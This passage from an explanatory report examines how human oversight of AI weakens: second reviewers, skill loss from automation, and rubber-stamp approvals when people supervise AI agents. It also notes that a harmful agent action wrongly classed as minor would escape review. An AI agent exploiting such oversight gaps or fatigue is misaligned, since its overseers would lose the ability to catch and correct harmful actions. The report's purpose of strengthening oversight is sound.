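A second reviewer can catch errors before they take effect. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Pairs of students and pilots who worked together showed no clear advantage over people working alone, so parallel review seems the better choice when cost allows.

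Parallel review also offers a way to estimate how many errors both people missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals:

$$\text{estimated number of errors} = \frac{\text{caught by A} \times \text{caught by B}}{\text{caught by both}}$$

If one assessor catches 12 wrong recommendations, the other catches 10, and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they caught 16, so they probably missed about four. The formula assumes that an error one assessor misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. In practice some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so the true number missed will tend to be higher.

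### Losing skill through long use

Overseers who are competent when appointed may not remain so. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that maintains operators' skills, while leaving them responsible for the difficult cases. Gan and Gan describe the clearest recent evidence, a study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI to help detect adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

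Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better system can leave an organisation worse prepared for a failure. In one example, an organisation with a weak automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because it no longer considers practice worthwhile for its staff. These numbers come from the model's assumptions and don't describe a real workplace. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so telling managers about the danger would not necessarily change their decision. They would need a rule that requires a minimum level of unaided performance.

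Training staff after the failure comes too late for the first cases. In another of the model's examples, staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. The organisation therefore has to start with about 37% more capability than the minimum it needs.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is worse for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. When an agent asks permission for its next step, its user becomes an overseer. The user may have to judge the action, remember the overall plan and follow a long record that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. After enough routine requests, people approve them without paying close attention.

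Mitchell and colleagues write that, in the long run, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let the agent do the work get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and beginners may never learn to do the task themselves. Careless approvals could also affect the agent, because developers commonly use human feedback to train AI models.

This argument combines findings about people who write essays with a chatbot and programmers' own accounts of supervising agents. This evidence makes a decline plausible but doesn't show how quickly overseers lose the ability to catch an agent's errors. Loss of skill is also different from loss of attention. A programmer who approves a harmful command at the end of a long day may recognise the danger immediately the next morning, and would benefit more from a break than from training.

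Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in interruptions at strategic points and design screens that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They recommend that deployers train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and preserve their skill in the underlying work.

The timing of the interruptions matters. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every five working days, among roughly 1,000 that should be approved. If the agent asked only before actions that are major or hard to undo, and these were 5% of the total, the user would have ten requests a day and could examine each one properly. But nobody would review a harmful action that the agent had wrongly classed as minor.

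The results for cognitive forcing suggest that interruptions will help in only some tasks. Rotating overseers is a sensible way to reduce fatigue, but those who move too often may never learn where a particular system fails.

To preserve skill, an organisation can give overseers some cases without the AI. It can also use these cases to check whether overseers can still do the work themselves, which it can't tell from their results with the AI. But in medicine, this could mean withholding a useful tool from real patients. Using old cases with known answers avoids that problem. Gan and Gan cite evidence that practice in simulations can teach some medical skills better than traditional training, although a set of exercises may not include the full range of cases a doctor meets at work.
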